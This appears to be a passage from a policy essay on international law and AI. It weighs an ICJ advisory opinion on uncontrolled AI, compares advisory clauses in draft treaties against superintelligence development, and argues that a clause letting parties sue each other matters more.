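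A finding of no prohibition would probably do more to prompt treaty talks on uncontrolled AI than to weaken them. Hardly any government now avoids research on such AI out of a belief that the law forbids it, so the finding would remove little existing restraint. It would also remove a common excuse for not negotiating. According to the Secretary-General's report, some states consider new legal measures on military AI unnecessary at present. A government could not easily say that about civilian AI once the Court had found that existing law contains no ban.

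The request would still have drawbacks. Negotiators sometimes win over reluctant governments by presenting a treaty as a restatement of duties they already have, and this finding would rule that out. Governments opposed to a treaty could also ask for talks to wait until the Court had answered, which might delay them by more than two years. The finding would not persuade the countries with the leading developers, and would mostly give an argument to governments that already wanted a treaty.

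A favourable answer could slow negotiations too. If the Court held that existing law already forbids AI launches, a nuclear power could say there was nothing left to negotiate, even though it had not agreed to any inspections.

The sponsors can avoid most of this risk by dropping the question about loss of control, since the question about preventing harm covers the same danger.

### An advisory clause in a treaty on superintelligence

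Governments that want a ban on uncontrolled AI will probably have to write one, and they could give a court a role in interpreting it. The most detailed published draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, tracks AI chips, and prohibits research that could lead to superintelligence.

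Article XI of the draft sets out a dispute procedure that gives no role to a court. A party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is inadequate, an Executive Council decides whether there was a violation, and may demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions.

This omission is odd, because Scher and colleagues modelled the article partly on Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They mention that the convention encourages parties to take disputes to the ICJ, but not its paragraph on advisory opinions, which the table includes. Two other drafts also lack an advisory clause.

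| Text | Who deals with a disagreement | Role of the ICJ |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | The parties, by negotiation or other peaceful means | None specified |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A council of 15 states, normally by majority | None |
| Scher and colleagues | A council that starts with the United States and China | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The parties, with help from its Executive Council | The parties may agree to go to the Court; the convention's governing bodies may request an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it |

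Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, leaves even the creation of an international agency to later negotiations, so at first there would be no permanent body to send a question. The other two drafts could adopt the chemical weapons clause with few changes:

> The Conference of the Parties and the Executive Council may each, with the authorisation of the UN General Assembly, request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on any legal question within the scope of this Agreement.

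The Assembly gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a similar authorisation in 1957, so the idea is not new. It would give the judges a prohibition to interpret, which would solve the main problem with the question about loss of control. The parties would also have accepted the procedure in advance, so they could not complain that a few outsiders had imposed it.

Unlike an opinion, the treaty could be updated as the technology changes. The drafts by Miotti in 2023 and Scher and colleagues in 2025 both set their main limit at 10^24 operations. By the time of the later draft, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had used about four times as many, and better methods were making models of any given size more capable. Both drafts therefore let officials or governments revise the limit. The Court could then interpret the rules on revision and leave the choice of limit to those officials or governments.

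Who votes on a request for an opinion could matter more than how the clause is worded. Scher and colleagues require their council to reach consensus before a surprise inspection. If a request for an opinion also needed consensus, either the United States or China could block it. In the version published with the book, each party has one vote in the Conference, so smaller countries would have a better chance there of sending a question.

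The Court would be far too slow for most of the disputes expected under these drafts. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping that parties would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. An advisory clause would work best for recurring general questions, such as whether a kind of research falls within the prohibition.

Under Article XII, a party may, as a last resort, sabotage or even attack facilities that are developing superintelligence, including in countries that never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and say that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But most governments reject self-defence against an attack that is not even imminent, and a treaty cannot take away the Charter rights of a country outside it. Negotiators should have an answer on whether such attacks would be lawful before anyone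 signs. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ even if the treaty has no advisory clause, and the answer might keep the negotiators from basing deterrence on an illegal threat.

An advisory clause also would not punish a company that broke the rules. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals. He worries about a company that develops AI unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another. An opinion could say that governments must prevent this, but they would still have to enforce the rules against the company.

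### Before the first case

An early opinion could be useful because a first case may come too late or never come. With ordinary accidents, lawyers can wait until someone is harmed and sues. But Scher and colleagues fear failures from which humanity could not recover, which would leave nobody to sue. Smaller incidents might not produce a judgment either. Australia, for example, has no obvious way to take the United States to the ICJ over the Medicare breach without American consent. In advisory proceedings, every government can give its view before it has to defend its conduct over an accident, and companies can learn what to expect before they build.

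A real case would give the Court evidence that an abstract question cannot, such as the logs of a particular agent, the warnings its developer received and the rules in force that day. The judges would also have to apply the standard of care, for example by deciding whether one inspection a year was enough, whereas in an advisory opinion they could simply say that governments must supervise developers. The winner could receive compensation.

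A lawsuit can also be much faster in an emergency. While a case continues, the ICJ can issue binding orders to protect the parties' rights, called provisional measures, which it cannot do in advisory proceedings. South Africa filed its genocide case against Israel on 29 December 2023, and the Court issued its first order four weeks later. If a laboratory were about to release a system that its neighbours considered uncontrollable, a lawsuit might produce an order in time, but a request for an advisory opinion would not. The neighbours could sue only if the laboratory's government had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If negotiators can win only one clause on the ICJ, they should therefore choose one that lets parties sue each other rather than one that lets them request advisory opinions.
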